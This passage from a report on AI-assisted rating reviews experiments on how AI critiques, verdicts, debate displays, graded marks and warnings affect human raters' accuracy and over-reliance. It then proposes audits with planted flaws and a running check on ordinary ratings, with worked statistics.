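| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row and the AI's own accuracy of 60.5% on these sentences.

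Search results with quotations were the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters more on sentences the AI had judged correctly, but on those it had misjudged, raters did about 16 points worse than people working alone, so they gained little overall. Showing only a verdict and a confidence score also misled raters when the AI was wrong.

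The two opposed fact-checks avoided this over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy, which was 64.9%, slightly but not significantly lower than without the AI. Even where the AI was right, raters did no better than the unassisted group. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have stopped reading because this display had twice as much text as any other. The researchers also hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, so this was a weak test of debate.

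The result for quotations also calls for caution. It was one of nine comparisons with the unassisted group, and its p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after a strict correction for all nine. The raters who saw only search results and quotations never saw the AI's wrong verdicts, and some of the quotations behind those verdicts were probably good. The 64.0% therefore doesn't show how raters would handle misleading evidence.

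The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round with more experienced raters from the same pool, unassisted accuracy on these sentences was 74.1%. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the fullest display, which included the confidence score, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. A company that tests a critique on new raters could find that it helps them, then later find that it makes the same raters less accurate.

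Every kind of help made raters slower. They took the longest with search results alone, perhaps because having nothing else to rely on made them read carefully. Raters still relied too much on wrong verdicts even when they could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right.

These experiments measure accuracy and over-reliance, and provide little evidence about narrowing. Raters judged one sentence at a time, so they had no other flaws to find. A wrong verdict could also mean that the AI had invented an error or overlooked one, and the results don't separate the two.

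For the /safedir program, a critic could provide evidence without a verdict by showing the output from a run with a missing file, including the misleading success message. A rater could check this in seconds. Ease of checking seems to matter, since *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them was easier than doing the task alone. But the critic still selects which runs to show. If it runs the program only with strange paths, the rater learns nothing about how the program handles missing files.

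### Rating before reading the critique

If raters finish their own review first, the critique can't influence where they look. Tufano and colleagues recommended this order for code review. They had not tested it, but they expected it to catch more issues without saving time.

Raters could find considerably more flaws by searching alone before reading the critique. In the earlier invented example of an answer with ten flaws, a rater finds five whether they work alone or start from the critique. A rater who searches alone and then reads the critique could find seven, made up of all four flagged flaws and three unflagged ones.

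This assumes that raters search as hard as they would if no critique were coming, which may not be true. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an eye-tracking study in which people covered less of an image on their first look when computer marks would follow than when they had no computer help. The study's researchers called the marks a "safety net". If the same happened to the rater in the example, and they found only two unflagged flaws on the first pass, they would still end up with six flaws instead of five.

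Kunar's own experiments come closest to testing this order on things the computer missed. People without medical training searched mammograms for cancers, which appeared in 100 of every 1,000 images. In the first experiment, the computer marked the wrong place on 20 of the 100 images with cancer and marked nothing on another 20. After looking at an image, participants could choose to see the marks, but they did so in only 34% of trials. The second experiment compared showing the marks from the start with always showing them after a first search. People missed fewer cancers when they searched first, and they didn't raise more false alarms.

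That result is an average over the cancers the computer marked and those it didn't, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to narrowing. The participants were also untrained. Still, the low use of optional marks is a warning to developers that many raters may not open an optional critique, and would then miss the extra flaws it would have helped them find.

Experiments on other decisions are less encouraging. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) analysed results from 199 online participants who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to get it, which was intended to make them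 think harder.

When the AI was wrong, participants given immediate advice picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those who used one of the other designs and 49% for those with no AI. The other designs therefore reduced over-reliance, but much of it remained. Overall accuracy was about the same, at 57% with the other designs and 56% with immediate advice.

These figures combine the three designs, which didn't differ significantly, so they don't show exactly how well choosing first worked. But people who choose first give their initial answer without AI help, just like people who have no AI. If they end up less accurate, they must have abandoned right answers after seeing wrong advice. A rating form can prevent much of this loss by saving the rater's first list of flaws and asking for a reason before they remove anything from it.

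Participants found the three designs more complex. On the full task of choosing both the ingredient and its substitute, the designs clearly helped people resist wrong advice only if they enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three similar interventions failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

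Committing to a judgment can also make people too reluctant to change it, which may be why the teaching experts in *EduPanel* rarely revised their scores. A rater who has just called an answer flawless may resist a correct critique of it.

Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) raises the more basic objection that such designs still end with the AI's opinion and only delay it. This matters for a decision with one right answer, because a late recommendation can still replace a good judgment. It matters less for a list of flaws, because a late critique can add to the list without replacing what the rater has already found.

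### Reasons for and against

Miller proposes instead that the AI give evidence for and against each option without recommending one. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tried this with 450 people in Germany who were reporting illegal posts on a simulated social network. Each person saw 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose which legal provision an illegal post violated. A third of them had no AI help, a third saw one recommended provision with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against the candidate provisions.

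The AI was right about one of the illegal posts and wrong about the other. When it was wrong, the for-and-against display gave the strongest arguments for the wrong provision. Participants who saw this display still chose the right provision 74.0% of the time, compared with 46.0% for those who saw a single wrong recommendation. When the AI was right, the figures were 82.0% and 86.7%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

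The arguments helped most when the AI favoured a provision close in meaning to the right one, which is encouraging because plausible mistakes are usually the hardest to catch. But people took longer with the arguments. When the AI was right, their median time was 236 seconds instead of 204. Their written explanations were no better, and they were no less likely to ask for severe action when the AI favoured an overly broad provision. A rater could similarly identify the right flaw but explain it badly or deduct too many points.

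For critiques, this is mainly evidence about false complaints. For example, CriticGPT's doubtful comment about the name of an encryption library would be easier to reject if a counterargument came with it. The two opposing fact-checks that Jain and colleagues tested had a similar purpose but didn't improve accuracy. The difference may be due to the length of the fact-checks or to the baseline, since Sekwenz and colleagues compared the arguments with a recommendation that was sometimes wrong, while Jain and colleagues compared theirs with no help.

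In the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, the list always included the right provision. A rater looking for flaws has no such list, and a critic can't generate arguments about a flaw it hasn't detected. It could, however, generate arguments for and against every part of an answer, including the parts where it detects no flaw. A rater would then at least have to consider the example code at the end of the /safedir program. But if the critic's argument that the code was fine was convincing, the rater might miss the false success message more often than with no comment.

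The order of the arguments may matter too. When Xu and colleagues showed people a model's two most likely answers, people tended to focus on the first and discount the second, even when the second was right. Developers could reduce any consistent effect of order by randomizing which side comes first.

Xu and colleagues also tried having a model divide each question into subtasks, nearly nine on average, and pass the ones it was unsure about to people. A critic could similarly give raters specific parts of an answer to check instead of a list of complaints. The subtasks improved accuracy by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts, but lowered it by 41.7 points on difficult science questions. They didn't help on three sets of questions about deception. The model had based the subtasks on the surface content of the conversations, such as gardening advice, and none of them was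 to check whether the AI was behaving deceptively. A critic that divides up a rater's work could leave out a kind of flaw in the same way.

### Graded marks and stronger warnings

Most critiques either mention a problem or leave it out. A critic model could instead shade every line of an answer by how likely it seems to contain a flaw, so that raters also see which lines are only slightly suspect.

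Graded marks gave a modest advantage in three small laboratory experiments on visual search. Volunteers looked at six patches of coloured dots and tried to find a target patch that was slightly redder than the others. A simulated computer aid either ringed only the patches it rated as likely targets, or ringed every patch in a colour that showed the estimated likelihood that it was the target. Volunteers distinguished targets from other patches better with the coloured rings, although the advantage was weak in the second experiment.

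The third experiment also tested graded marks that appeared only on the likely targets. People were still more accurate with these than with all-or-nothing marks, and adding fainter marks on the less likely patches did not improve accuracy significantly further. For unflagged flaws, the fainter marks are the important ones, because they correspond to problems that a critic suspects but wouldn't normally mention. The experiments measured overall accuracy with artificial images and give little reason to think that faint marks would make people search more widely.

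Taib and colleagues tested mammography readers with an AI that scored each region it marked, and the scores did not keep the readers from narrowing their search. A low score on a line of code could even lead a rater to think the line is safe.

A warning is easier to add than a new display. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested a mild and a stronger warning on untrained people searching mammograms. The mild warning, that the computer's marks could cause them to miss a cancer, had no effect. The stronger warning, combined with an instruction to ignore the marks, reduced both false alarms and missed cancers when the marks were wrong. People still benefited from correct marks, perhaps because a red box draws the eye even when people don't intend to use it.

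When only one image in ten contained a target, though, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not misses. *The message matters*, a later study of how computer messages affect cancer detection, interprets the earlier results as showing that people search more thoroughly when they believe the system is less accurate. This explanation does not fit the result for rare targets well, because a more thorough search should have found more of them. Serious flaws in a good model's answers may also be rare, so a warning might help raters reject false complaints without helping them find the flaws a critique omits. Jain and colleagues put warnings on all their displays, and raters still followed wrong verdicts.

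### An audit with planted flaws

A developer can't tell from these experiments how much a particular critic narrows the search of a particular group of raters, but it can find out with an audit.

Experts plant a serious flaw in each of several ordinary answers, choosing kinds of flaw that the critic is known to miss. The critic then reviews the altered answers, and the developer keeps those where the critique comments on something else but not on the planted flaw. Raters judge these answers with or without the critique, assigned at random, with the same instructions and pay. Finally, someone who doesn't know which raters had the critique decides whether each rater reported the planted flaw.

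Suppose each group produces 100 ratings. Unassisted raters report the planted flaw in 50% of theirs, and assisted raters in 35%. The estimated narrowing is 15 percentage points, and its standard error is:

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 100 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 100) ≈ 0.069, or about 7 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 29 points, so the critique probably narrows the search, but the effect could be trivial or very large. The developer was also somewhat lucky to detect it. If the true difference is 15 points, an audit of this size has only about a 58% chance of producing a statistically significant result. Raising that to 80% takes about 170 ratings per group.

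The calculation treats all the ratings as independent. If each rater contributes five ratings to one group, and ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error rises to about 8 points and the interval includes zero. Using more raters with fewer ratings each would make the audit more precise. The developer could also have each rater judge some answers with a critique and some without, which would remove much of the variation between people, but habits from the assisted ratings might carry over to the unassisted ones.

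A third group could review each answer alone and then see the critique. If its members find fewer planted flaws on their first pass than the unassisted group does, expecting a critique is making them search less. If they find as many and keep them on the final list, the developer has direct evidence that showing the critique second prevents narrowing for these flaws.

The audit takes expert time as well as ratings, because a clumsy flaw would be too easy to find or would make raters suspicious. The developer also has to keep the uncorrected ratings out of the training data. In the example, 65 of the 100 assisted ratings overlook a serious flaw that the developer knows is there.

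### A running check on ordinary work

An audit covers only the kinds of flaw the critic is already known to miss. To discover others, a developer can have the critic review every answer but hide its critique from raters in a small random sample of ordinary ratings. Experts then check which of the flaws raters reported are real and missing from the critique, both in this sample and in a random sample of assisted ratings.

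The developer doesn't need a complete list of flaws for this comparison. The critic has reviewed both samples, and the raters who saw its comments were chosen at random, so the two sets of answers should contain about the same number of unflagged flaws.

Suppose a company collects 10,000 ratings a month and withholds the critique for 500 of them. Answers have one serious flaw on average. Assisted raters find 60% of these flaws, and unassisted raters find 45%. For 500 answers of each kind, the results might be:

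| | Critique hidden | Critique shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged flaws found | 165 | 260 |
| Unflagged flaws found | 60 | 40 |
| Total | 225 | 300 |

In one month, assisted raters find 75 more flaws in total but 20 fewer of the unflagged ones, a drop of a third. If the counts vary like those of independent random events, the difference of 20 has a standard error of about 10, so one month gives only borderline evidence. After three months with the same pattern, the difference would be 60 with a standard error of about 17, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

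With the check, raters miss 75 more serious flaws a month, which lowers the share found across all 10,000 ratings from 60% to 59.25%. The company could recover most of the 75 by having a second rater review the same 500 answers with the critique, which would add 5% to the number of ratings it pays for. Showing the critique to the first rater afterwards would cost less, but raters who learned to expect it might search less carefully, and the sample would no longer show how they work without a critic.

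The check has to continue after a good first result, because critics change and raters gain experience. The 60 unflagged flaws found each month are also worth reading individually. If several involve misleading messages, for example, the developer can plant more of these in the next audit and add examples to the next critic's training data.
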